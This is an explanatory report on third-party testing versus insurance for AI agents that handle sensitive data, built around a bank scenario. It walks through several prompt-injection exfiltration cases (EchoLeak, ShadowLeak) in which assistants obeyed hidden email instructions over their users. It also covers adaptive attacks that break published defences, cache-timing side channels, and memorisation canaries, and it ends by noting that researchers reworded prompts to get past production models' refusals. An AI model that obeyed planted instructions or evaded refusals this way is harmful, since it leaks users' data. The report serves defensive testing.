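# Separating third-party testing from insurance for AI systems that handle sensitive data

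## What a test does and what an insurance policy does

A company that lets an AI system read its customers' personal records, or confidential material such as source code, can ask for two kinds of protection. One is a third-party test, in which someone other than the system's maker examines the system's behavior and reports whether it leaks data. The other is an insurance policy, under which an insurer pays for specified losses if data leaks anyway. Some firms now sell the two together, so buyers can easily mistake either one for a substitute for the other.

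Suppose a bank is considering a customer-support agent built and sold by a small vendor. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as looking up an account or issuing a refund, with little human supervision. To answer questions, this agent needs access to the bank's records on 200,000 customers, including names, addresses, account numbers and transactions. The vendor sells the same agent to other companies and rents the underlying language model from a larger supplier. The bank's managers worry that the agent might show records to someone who should not see them, a risk that a test can help them judge. They also worry that such a small vendor might be unable to pay for the damage, which an insurance policy can help with.

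### What a test delivers

A test takes place before the bank hands over any data. The tester tries to make the agent misbehave, ideally in the same setup the bank would use but with made-up records. The tester might pose as one customer and ask for another's balance, or hide instructions in an email that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. The tester repeats these attempts in many wordings, counts how often the agent leaks data, and grades the failures by seriousness. The vendor fixes what it can, and the tester tries again. The test produces a report, which goes first to whoever commissioned it, usually the vendor. The vendor then shows it to buyers who ask.

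The accounting firm KPMG offers an example of what such a report contains. CFO Dive reported that KPMG put an AI product called aIQ Capture through more than 900 technical tests, including prompt injection attacks, and said they found no critical or major vulnerabilities. First-round results are often worse. Rune Kvist is chief executive of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in a first round of testing, and that the rate often falls by 90% after repairs. Those figures would leave about one attempt in forty succeeding, which is a large improvement, but an attacker who can keep trying could still get through. The figures also come from a company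 that sells certification, and Kvist did not name the systems tested.

The terms "standard", "audit" and "certificate" often appear alongside "test" but mean different things. A standard is a written set of requirements. An audit is a check of a vendor's documents, settings and practices against those requirements, and it may include a test. A certificate is a statement that a named system met a named standard at a given time. The difference between an audit and a test matters most to the bank. An auditor can confirm that the vendor has installed a filter to stop the agent from revealing one customer's details to another, but finding out whether the filter works requires a test.

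American bank regulators already expect inquiries of this kind. The *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued in 2023, lists what a bank typically considers before choosing an outside supplier, including independent testing of the supplier's controls, the results of penetration tests (authorised attempts to break in), accountants' reports, certificates and the supplier's finances. If a supplier cannot or will not provide some of this, the bank can look for other evidence, add its own controls or choose another supplier. The guidance predates most AI agents, but *Regulatory guidance on third-party risk management for banks* (2023, updated August 2026), from the consulting firm RSM, still treats it as the foundation.

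The regulators add that using a supplier does not reduce a bank's responsibility. AIUC takes the same position on its certificates. Its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, says that neither assurance nor certification guarantees safety or shifts accountability away from the bank. The bank, not the tester, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

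A test can miss a flaw because the tester doesn't think of the attack that a thief later uses, or because the vendor changes the agent a week after the report. Kvist conceded to The Cognitive Revolution that anyone can breach any system with enough effort, and that deciding when to stop testing is a judgement about cost and confidence. A mistaken clean report can also cause harm, because it may persuade the bank to hand over records that it would otherwise have withheld. Unless a contract requires it, the tester pays nothing towards the loss.

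### What a policy delivers

An insurance policy pays out after a loss. Before selling one, the insurer assesses the risk to decide whether to cover it and at what price (underwriting). The policyholder then pays that price (the premium), usually once a year. If a covered loss occurs, the policyholder bears an agreed first part of it (the deductible), and the insurer pays the rest up to a maximum (the limit). The contract also contains exclusions, which name losses the insurer will not pay for.

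Who receives the insurer's money depends on who holds the policy. If the bank holds it, the insurer pays the bank. If the vendor holds it, the insurer pays on the vendor's behalf, and the bank receives money only if it has a valid claim against the vendor or the policy names the bank as an insured. Both arrangements may be available. Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, described AIUC's planned policies as covering customers as well as vendors. Some vendors instead promise compensation from their own funds. Kvist thought this was a good practice, but that the vendor may not have enough money to keep the promise. A policy addresses this problem, which is the bank's second worry, by putting an insurer's capital behind the vendor.

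Insurance money repairs only part of the damage from a leak. It can pay for lawyers, customer notices and compensation, but it cannot make 200,000 records secret again. Stan (2026) observed in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that insurance leaves the question of legal fault open and makes someone contractually responsible for the cost.

A policy fails when it doesn't pay for a loss. The loss may fall under an exclusion or exceed the limit, or the insurer and the customer may disagree about whether the wording covers a mistake by an AI system. Similar disputes followed when companies began claiming for computer-related losses in the 2000s. Rajiv Dattani, who founded AIUC with Kvist and Brandon Wang, told The Cognitive Revolution that insurers and their customers spent years suing each other over what the older policies covered.

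Insurers have started to rewrite their contracts for AI, and the changes do not always favour the buyer. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* cites research by the broker Willis on professional liability insurance, which covers claims over faulty professional work. Willis found that between January 2025 and January 2026, insurers in that market moved from leaving AI unmentioned to explicitly covering or excluding it. If the bank relied on a policy that the vendor bought some years ago, it would need to check whether the wording changed at the last renewal.

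### Tested or not, insured or not

Neither instrument implies the other, and a buyer can meet all four combinations.

Plenty of software comes with neither third-party testing nor insurance. Dattani remarked that traditional business software often carries no insurance, and that a customer might get some credit towards future service when it fails. In the experience of Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, many small AI companies grew out of weekend projects and had no protections at all. If the bank bought from such a vendor, it would not know how readily the agent leaks data, and it would have to absorb any loss the vendor could not pay. Kvist pointed out that somebody underwrites the risk even here. By going ahead, the bank has in effect priced that risk by guesswork.

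The bank might instead have a test report and no policy. It could use the report to narrow the agent's access, for example by withholding account numbers, and then bear the remaining risk itself, either by choice or because no insurer would take it. In another interview, summarised by The Pedowitz Group, a marketing consultancy, Dattani accepted that some AI systems may be uninsurable. The example was systems that touch sensitive health data, where even a 99% pass rate may not be good enough because failures in the remaining 1% cost too much. Dattani thought this acceptable as long as the buyer learns how risky the system is. On that view, a test is useful even when no insurer will offer a policy.

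Insurance without a test may be the most common of the four, if AIUC's research is right. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, AIUC and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in "silent" cover. This means conventional policies under which an insurer may have to pay for an AI system's mistakes, although nobody considered AI when setting the price. An insurer that has not noticed a risk will not have asked for a test, though a vendor or buyer may have arranged one for other reasons. Some people in the industry call the warnings overblown and consider them a campaign to sell new AI policies. AIUC does sell such policies, so the exact share should be treated with some caution. It is easier to accept that silent cover exists, since it follows from policies that never mention AI.

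Some vendors have both testing and insurance. ElevenLabs put its AI voice agents through 5,835 technical tests across 14 risk categories and earned AIUC's certificate, through which it became the first company to go live with a policy of this kind. Lovable, whose agent writes software, followed in August 2026, and Stan reported that cover for its customers through Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace, came with the certificate. Even when a vendor has both, one can fail without the other. The testers may miss the flaw that causes a leak, and the insurer may still pay for it. Or the testers may do their work well, and the one leak that gets through may fall under an exclusion in the policy.

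### Dattani's distinction

Dattani, whose company sells both testing and insurance, suggested treating them separately in the interview that The Cognitive Revolution released on 30 November 2025. Labenz had suggested that everyone who runs an AI application would soon need insurance, much as every driver does, and asked whether there were exceptions. Dattani replied, "I might separate the insurance from the third party testing", and said that for almost every valuable use, somebody who is "not just marking their own homework" needs to test whether the system can safely take in customer data or a company's private intellectual property.

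Dattani was more tentative about insurance. One possibility Dattani raised was that the riskiest deployments, and those that create externalities (harm to people outside the deal), "really should be insured", while others could do without. Dattani's example of a deployment that could do without was Labenz's company, which makes advertisements for local businesses and would lose little if a stranger saw them. Under this rule, the bank needs a test and probably a policy too, because a leak would hurt its customers, who had no say in the choice of agent. It is less clear that the rule works in general, because Dattani also said that some of the riskiest systems may be uninsurable.

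AIUC's business is relevant to judging the advice. In a notice that KPMG published in 2026, AIUC describes its trade as "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents". It writes a standard for agents called AIUC-1, accredits the outside auditors who check a vendor's controls, runs the technical tests itself and issues the certificate. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that AIUC also joined with the American accountants' body, the AICPA, in October 2026 to offer an assurance certification for AI systems. Goldman reported that the company launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, and *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reported a $40 million raise in September 2026. Kvist had been an early employee of the AI developer Anthropic. Dattani had been a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, working with insurers, and then chief operating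 officer of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models.

Dattani described AIUC's insurance role as that of a managing general agent, a firm that designs, prices and sells policies while an insurer pays the claims. The insurers pay AIUC according to the profit they make on the policies, so heavy losses would cut its income. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most consequential question about the certificate. AIUC discloses a commercial interest in the spread of third-party assurance, and Labenz told listeners about having invested in the company.

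Dattani's remark that some firms can skip insurance is slightly more credible because it goes against AIUC's interest in selling policies. AIUC also sells outside tests, so the claim that nearly everyone needs one requires independent support.

Others think the two work best together. Kvist, for example, told Goldman that insurance and standards "go hand-in-hand". The reasoning is that an insurer who must pay for leaks has a motive to insist on strict tests, and that the test results give the insurer a basis for setting the premium.

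## Testing whether the system gives data to the wrong person

Testing whether the bank's support agent leaks data starts with defining who the wrong person is. It could be another customer, an employee without clearance, another company that uses the same vendor, or a stranger who has only sent the bank an email. Each would reach the data by a different route, so the tester maps the routes first and then tries them one at a time, using only made-up records. Separate tests cover what data the vendor keeps and what a model learns from it.

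### The data-path map

One side of the map shows where text enters the agent. For the bank, these places include customers' questions, attachments, incoming emails, any web page the agent may open, and text that staff copy into the chat window. Any of these may contain sensitive data, instructions from an attacker, or both. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart.

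The tester lists what the agent can reach, such as the customer database, the refund tool and a mailbox, and which login it uses for each. Suppose the agent looks up accounts with a single login that opens all 200,000 records. Then only the model's behaviour prevents one customer from seeing another's balance. If the agent instead has only the logged-in customer's access rights, the database will block requests for other customers' records whatever the model does.

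The obvious way for data to leave the system is in the answer on the screen. Data can also leave in an email the agent sends, a web address it opens (the address itself can contain data), messages to other agents, or logs that the vendor's engineers read.

A tester who checks only what appears on the screen will miss some of these leaks. *AgentLeak* (2026) is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for systems in which several agents divide the work. It covers 1,000 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. The researchers recorded 4,979 runs by systems built on five models, and examined the agents' messages to each other and their shared memory as well as their final answers. They concluded that the privacy risk is often in the internal messages, which a check of final answers would miss. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products.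 Whether an internal message counts as a leak is also debatable. For the bank, it would be one if the second agent belonged to another company, or if people without clearance could read the messages.

*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, reports that sensitive data can leak at any step of an agent's work, and that every benchmark it covers tests only one kind of place where data sits or moves. The bank therefore can't rely on a benchmark score for the underlying model to cover the whole map, so somebody has to test the assembled agent.

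AIUC-1, the standard AIUC wrote for agents, covers much of the same material. According to the consultancy CompliancePoint, AIUC-1's controls include limits on data access by user role and safeguards against exposing one customer's data to another or leaking personal data through outputs and logs. The tests below check whether such safeguards work.

### Asking without permission

The simplest test needs two made-up customers. The tester logs in as one and asks for the other's balance, first directly and then with a pretext, such as claiming to be a spouse or a bank employee. The tester also asks questions whose answers would reveal something without giving a figure, such as whether the other customer's rent has gone through. The tester then does the same with staff accounts, for example by logging in as a branch clerk and asking for records that only the fraud team should see.

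The agent fails if it reveals any detail that the person asking has no right to know. Even confirming that somebody has an account at the bank can count as a failure. A careful tester also records near misses, in which the agent fetches the wrong record and then declines to show it. The record is still in the text the agent is working from, and perhaps in a log, so a later question might lead the agent to reveal it.

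Cases are harder when the person asking has a right to only some of the information. For example, a husband is entitled to information about a joint account but not about his wife's own savings. Researchers often handle such cases with the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient's diagnosis, for instance, may go to a doctor but not to a loan officer.

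In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) built a large test on this idea. They used ten made-up profiles from an earlier benchmark, each with about 147 personal facts, and 49 tasks such as negotiating with a landlord. One agent held a person's facts and talked to a second agent that played the landlord or whatever other role the task required. Pairing each profile with the nine others on every task gave 4,410 dialogues. They used one model to identify which facts were disclosed, and labels from another, GPT-5, to determine which of those should have stayed private.

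The leakiest model in the test disclosed about 4.7% of the facts it should have withheld, and the least leaky about 0.8%. But the least leaky model also shared only 24.5% of the facts the task required, compared with 45.6% for the leakiest. None of the seven models scored high on the task and low on leaks. Testers therefore have to measure usefulness as well as leakage, because an agent that shared nothing would pass every leak test.

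Sharma and colleagues also compared one-turn and six-turn dialogues on a smaller set of models, and found that leakage rose up to threefold in the longer dialogues. All their models were openly downloadable and fairly small, and none of the dialogues included an attacker, so the percentages probably don't apply to a commercial support agent. The effect of length seems more likely to apply, since each further turn is another chance to reveal too much. This gives the bank's tester a reason to hold whole conversations instead of asking single questions.

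### Looking for one customer's data in another's account

The bank's vendor sells the same agent to other companies. A cross-customer leak occurs when one company's data reaches another through something they share, such as a search index, a store of recent answers or a log. The bank cannot test for this alone because it has no access to any other company's account, so the vendor has to give the tester at least two accounts.

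The tester plants canaries in the first account. These are made-up records that exist nowhere else, such as a customer with an invented name and a random account number. The tester then uses the second account to ask about that customer, ask general questions whose answers might draw on the record, and search whatever logs and exports the second company can see. Any appearance of the canary proves a leak, and nobody has to judge whether the disclosure was appropriate. If the canary doesn't appear, the agent might still have revealed a paraphrase or a fragment, so the tester needs to search for those too.

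*Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) describes an experiment of this type. The researchers gave each customer organisation its own copy of the language model and its own confidential documents, then tried to extract each customer's documents through every other customer's copy. They measured how often this worked across all ordered pairs of customers. The number of pairs grows quickly, from twenty with five customers to ninety with ten. None of the attack prompts obtained another customer's data.

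This result applies to the easy case, in which each customer has a separate copy. A vendor that runs all its customers on one shared copy, which is cheaper, could not rely on it. The researchers also defined separate leak rates for stolen database credentials and for shared logs, two routes that questioning the agent would not reveal.

### Hiding instructions in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection test, the attacker doesn't need to log in. The tester hides instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read while doing ordinary work for a user. The instructions tell the agent to find a canary in the bank's test data and send it to an address the tester controls. If the canary arrives, the system has failed seriously. If the agent looks up the canary but doesn't send it, the system has still failed, because the agent followed an outsider's instructions and only a later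 safeguard stopped the data from leaving.

The best-known real case is EchoLeak, a flaw that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a worker's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked. An outsider sent an employee one email, which the employee did not have to click on. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot read the email along with internal documents, followed the email's instructions, and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. The employee's software loaded that address automatically, sending the details out with the request.

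Microsoft had safeguards in place. One filter looked for injected instructions but missed the email, which read like normal business correspondence. Another removed outside links from answers but failed to recognise one form of link. A further rule blocked unapproved websites, but the attack went through one of Microsoft's own services, which was on the approved list. It took an attempt at the whole chain to show that these safeguards together did not stop the attack.

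Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used the flaw. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5 (high). Whether a test report can state "no critical vulnerabilities" therefore depends partly on who rates the severity.

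According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher found an earlier flaw similar to EchoLeak in Copilot in February 2024. That attack also began with an email, but it required the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and within about six months Aim had a version that needed no click. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant by no longer displaying links at all. Blocking a route for leaking data makes an assistant somewhat less convenient, but it works however cleverly an attacker words the email.

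Data can leave an AI system by routes the buyer can't see. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's research agent when users connected it to their Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent collect data from the inbox and send it to an outside address. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, the request might never have shown up in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, and there was no evidence of a campaign against users. A tester who owns the receiving address would catch a leak like this, but could miss it by watching only the bank's network.

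### Attackers who adapt

Vendors usually respond to failures like these by adding defences, which often appear to work very well when a tester repeats the attacks that prompted them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with new attacks. Most had been reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model.

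The difference was that earlier evaluations had mostly used static attacks, a fixed list written before the defence existed, while Nasr and colleagues used adaptive ones. Their software generated an attack, measured how close it came to succeeding, revised it and tried again, with no tight limit on computing time. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

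More than 90% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the defences. Two defences that make the user's real request more prominent let through as few as 1% of the static attacks on one benchmark, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with static attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Filters that screen text for hostile instructions did little better, though one held the rate to 71%. On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors together succeeded on every test.

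These attackers had advantages that a thief might lack, including many tries and, in some cases, the filter's confidence score as feedback. The defences were also mostly research prototypes on models that are now old. The result still bears on what a test can establish. Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can never prove a defence robust and can at most fail to break it. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence the harder the tester tried to break the defence.

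The underlying models have improved a good deal since then. Developers publish injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to a VentureBeat article, Anthropic is unusual in separating its results by the kind of work the model is doing. The table combines figures from that article, an earlier VentureBeat report, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

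| Claude model | Setting | Attacks that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0 of 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen | 17.8% on the first attempt; 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with added safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Web browser | About 31% before safeguards | VentureBeat |
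| Opus 5 | Web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |

The same model could be safe in one setting and easy to hijack in another, so a buyer would have learned very little from a single figure for "Opus 4.6". The newer model also did worse than the older one in the coding setting, but this might be because the attack was stronger rather than because the model was weaker.

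The cards from autumn 2026 show further improvement, with one exception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark of injection through material the model reads. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection evaluation in the card. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that the new model is worse than before at resisting hostile text that staff paste in themselves. A bank employee could do this by copying a customer's letter into the chat window, so the map should include pasted text.

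OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The two companies' positions are compatible because attack success rates can fall a long way without reaching zero.

A vendor's finished agent can do much worse than the model inside it, because the vendor adds tools, logins and instructions. Kvist reported failure rates for such agents of up to 25% in a first round of testing, and often 90% lower after repairs. These rates cover attacks in general, so the share that exposed data may be smaller. If repairs cut a 25% rate to 2.5%, and each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of getting through within 28 attempts.

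It is unclear how much of the 90% drop would remain against an adaptive attacker. The repairs Kvist described to The Cognitive Revolution were mostly filters and monitoring, and filters are among the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke. When Labenz raised their paper in the interview, Kvist answered that AIUC tests in several rounds and keeps adding attacks from new incidents and research. That is better than repeating an old list, but even a recent attack is static if nobody adapts it to the vendor's defences. Kvist also did not say how much of the drop came from attacks the vendor had already seen.

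### What no leaks in 3,000 attempts means

Suppose the tester makes 3,000 hostile attempts on the bank's agent and finds no leaks. The true leak rate could still be above zero, since a rare failure may not turn up in 3,000 attempts. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and assume for now that the attempts are independent, so the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of seeing no leaks is then (1 − *p*)^3,000. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives just under 0.1%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, gives nearly the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of attempts.

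The result is a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on the leak rate. If the true rate were higher, a test of this size would have found at least one leak more than 95% of the time.

Suppose hostile people start 10,000 conversations with the agent in a year. At a rate of 0.1%, about ten of those conversations would end in a leak. The real number may be lower, or even zero, but the test has not ruled out ten. To lower the bound to one leak a year, the tester would need 30,000 clean attempts. By the same rule, Opus 4.6's clean record over 200 coding attempts is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%, and Opus 5's clean record over 129 browser scenarios is compatible with failures in up to 2.3% of similar scenarios.

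If one of the 3,000 attempts succeeds, the bound rises to about 0.16%, or sixteen leaks a year. The vendor will presumably repair the flaw, but the repaired agent is a different system, so the tester has to start the count again rather than rerun only the attempt that succeeded.

The leak rate also doesn't measure how much data each leak exposes. A customer who talks the agent into revealing a neighbour's balance obtains one record, whereas a successful injection could send out everything the agent's login can open. The map shows this difference, and narrowing the login would limit the damage even if the leak rate stayed the same.

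The attempts are usually not independent, because testers often reword a basic idea many times. If the 3,000 attempts consist of 100 ideas in thirty wordings each, and the wordings of an idea tend to fail together, the test may provide little more information than 100 independent attempts would. The bound is then nearer 3%, which allows 300 leaks a year.

Published results show that the outcomes of repeated attempts are correlated. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one strong attack, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and more than 99% after a hundred. Presumably some targets failed within a few attempts while others withstood all of them.

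If the tester counted single questions, the 0.1% bound applies only to single questions. A hostile customer is likely to keep talking, and based on figures from Sharma and colleagues, a six-turn conversation might leak up to three times as much as a single question.

The choice of attacks is a bigger problem than independence, because the calculation treats the 3,000 attempts as a fair sample of what the agent will face, and thieves won't limit themselves to the tester's list. The model with special training against injection let through 2% of one benchmark's static attacks. More attacks of the same kind, however many, would have measured that 2% more precisely but would not have revealed the 96% figure that mattered for a determined attacker. The bound therefore applies only to attacks like those the tester tried, and not to attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

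The bound also lapses when the agent changes. The bank's vendor rents its model from a larger supplier, which may replace it with a newer one. Opus 5.5 was at least as good as its predecessor on the injection tests in its card but worse on pasted text, so even an upgrade can let data out by a route the older model blocked. New tools can too. If the vendor lets the agent browse the web, attacks can come in and data can get out by routes that weren't on the tester's map, and the earlier attempts give no information about either. To try to keep up with such changes, certificates require repeat tests.

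A buyer's settings can also differ from the ones the vendor had tested. Kvist said that AIUC was experimenting with certifying particular deployments, such as a bank's voice agent with that bank's policies and customers. He said that testing in the buyer's own environment gives the most assurance. For the bank, that would mean 3,000 attempts on the agent it will use, with the logins that agent will have.

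## Testing whether the system keeps data or learns from it

The bank also needs to know what happens to its data after a conversation ends. Vendors usually promise that they will delete the data on time, that nobody will train a model on it, and that other customers won't reach it through shared infrastructure. Each promise has to hold for both the vendor and the larger supplier whose model the vendor rents. Separation from other customers is the easiest promise to test from outside, and deletion is the hardest.

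| Promise | What an outsider can test | What needs inside access | What rests on contract alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing through common infrastructure | Whether canaries or response times in one account reveal another account's data | Which indexes, logs and caches customers share | That the vendor and its supplier will keep the same setup |
| No training on the data | Whether a later model reproduces a canary | How strongly the model prefers a canary; where the training data came from | What anyone does later with data they have stored |
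| Deletion on time | Whether a deleted canary reappears | Searches of databases, logs and backups | Copies that nobody disclosed; exceptions for legal duties |

### Response times and shared caches

Planting a canary in one account and looking for it from another catches data that reaches an answer, a log or an export. But a shared cache can leak information even if the agent never displays another customer's data. A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can start its answer. Many suppliers use prompt caching, which stores the intermediate results and reuses them when a later prompt begins with the same text, so the answer usually starts sooner. If customers share a cache, an answer that starts quickly suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same opening.

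Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, turned this into a test that requires only ordinary accounts. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters up to 25 times from one account, the victim. From a second account, the attacker, they sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending, and timed how long the first word took to come back. For comparison, they timed prompts that were random throughout, which no cache could already contain. They collected 250 timings of each kind and checked whether the two sets differed. They reported caching only if chance would produce such a difference less than once in 100 million tests. They also ran the test with two accounts in one organisation, and then with two in different organisations, to find out how widely a supplier shared its cache.

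In September and October 2024, researchers tested 17 suppliers and found caching at eight. Seven of the eight shared a cache among all their customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so only for a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search. The chat models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared a cache only within a customer's organisation, as the companies' documentation stated. Each test of a chat model cost less than $10. The researchers informed the suppliers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, including ending the sharing between organisations and updating their documentation.

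An attacker could learn only a limited amount this way. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct unknown prompts piece by piece and failed, because they couldn't reliably detect one more matching piece and a single mistake ruins the rest. But they thought an attack might be easier if prompts followed a known template with blanks for personal details. A bank's agent could well use such a template. An attacker could then fill in a guess, such as a customer's name, and see whether the answer comes quickly. This would work best if a long fixed passage followed the blank, since a correct guess would extend the match through all of it.

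A positive result from this test is stronger evidence than a negative one. DeepSeek openly caches prompts and reports in its responses how much of each prompt came from the cache, yet Gu and colleagues found no difference in its timings. The miss was harmless because DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate, but the test could miss a shared cache in the same way.

The suppliers' repairs may also fail to protect a bank that buys through a smaller vendor. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) ran a similar audit on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025, and all three kept accounts apart when Fahey used them directly. Fahey then reached them through OpenRouter, a service that passes its users' requests to many suppliers under its own login. All of those users looked like one organisation to the suppliers, and sharing between accounts returned at all three. The hit rate between accounts was 100% in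 Groq's usage data and 4.8% in OpenAI's. The sharing stopped when users supplied their own logins for the underlying supplier.

The bank's vendor may also send every customer's requests under one login. The bank's tester should therefore run the timing test through the vendor's agent, from two customer accounts, even if the supplier has a clean record. Somebody has to inspect the vendor's system to find out which indexes, logs and backups customers share. After the inspection, only the contract stops the vendor from changing the setup.

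### Canaries in training data

Training creates a different risk because a model can memorise a passage from its training data and later reproduce it for anyone who prompts it in the right way. Reproducing a customer record is a privacy breach, and if the passage is source code, its owner might also lose trade secret protection.

The standard test for memorisation comes from Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*. It works as follows:

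1. The tester writes a sentence with a blank, such as "The random number is ...", and fills the blank with nine random digits. This is the canary.
2. The tester adds the canary to the training data, once or many times, and trains a model in exactly the way the vendor would.
3. The tester uses the model to calculate a probability for the sentence with every possible number in the blank, and sorts the versions from most to least likely. The canary's position in the list is its rank.

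Carlini and colleagues convert the rank into a measure called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the canary)

Nine digits allow a billion possible canaries, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. A canary that ranks first has the highest possible exposure, about 29.9 bits, because log₂ of its rank is zero. One that ranks 1,000th has an exposure of about 19.9 bits, and one halfway down the list has an exposure of 1 bit.

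Exposure also measures how unlikely the result would be if the model had never seen the canary. Because the digits are random, the canary would be equally likely to land anywhere in the list. The chance of an exposure of at least *x* bits would therefore be 2^−*x*. An exposure of at least 10 bits would occur by chance about once in a thousand tests, and one of at least 29.9 bits about once in a billion.

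In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the number 281265017, known as a canary, to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the text. The canary ranked first, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed by one digit. Yet letting the model complete the sentence by choosing the most likely digit at each step would not have produced the canary, because the most likely first digit was 0 and the canary began with 2. The test can therefore detect memorisation that would not show up in an ordinary conversation.

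*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses the same measure to study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. It notes that exposure values depend on the set of candidates. The exposure of a four-digit PIN, for example, can't exceed 13.3 bits, however well the model has memorised it. A test report that gives an exposure value but not the number of candidates is therefore hard to interpret.

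How much a model memorises a canary depends heavily on how often the canary appears in the training data. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails and which Google had trained on the emails of millions of users. The model showed no measurable memorisation of canaries that made up about one in a billion training sequences. Even a canary that the researchers inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which made it about 1,000 times as likely as a random phrase. In their wider experiments, only differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, removed memorisation completely, but it also made the models somewhat less useful.

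The full test requires control over the training data and access to the model's probabilities, and the bank's tester will normally have neither. The tester can instead plant canaries in the bank's test account, use the agent normally, wait for the vendor or its supplier to release a new model, and try to extract the canaries from it. The tester has to query the new model without access to the test account, since the agent could otherwise look the canaries up. Extracting a canary would be strong evidence that somebody had trained on the data, but failing to extract any would reveal little, because the Smart Compose results show that a model can be trained on a rare record without any measurable sign of it.

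The rest of the evidence has to come from settings and records. OpenAI writes in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it doesn't train on business data by default. An auditor can check whether the bank's vendor has changed that default and trace where the vendor's training data came from. Neither check rules out the vendor later training on data it has stored.

### What researchers have extracted from released models

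Outsiders can also test a released model by trying to extract text they know was in its training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual method. The tester takes a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it produces the other 50.

More recent work has recovered far longer passages. In 2025, Cooper and others extracted entire books almost word for word from Llama 3.1 70B, an openly downloadable model, using only a short piece of the text as a prompt. Commercial products have safeguards against this, so Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue word for word, and kept asking for more.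 If a model refused, they swapped characters and shuffled words in the instruction until a version worked.

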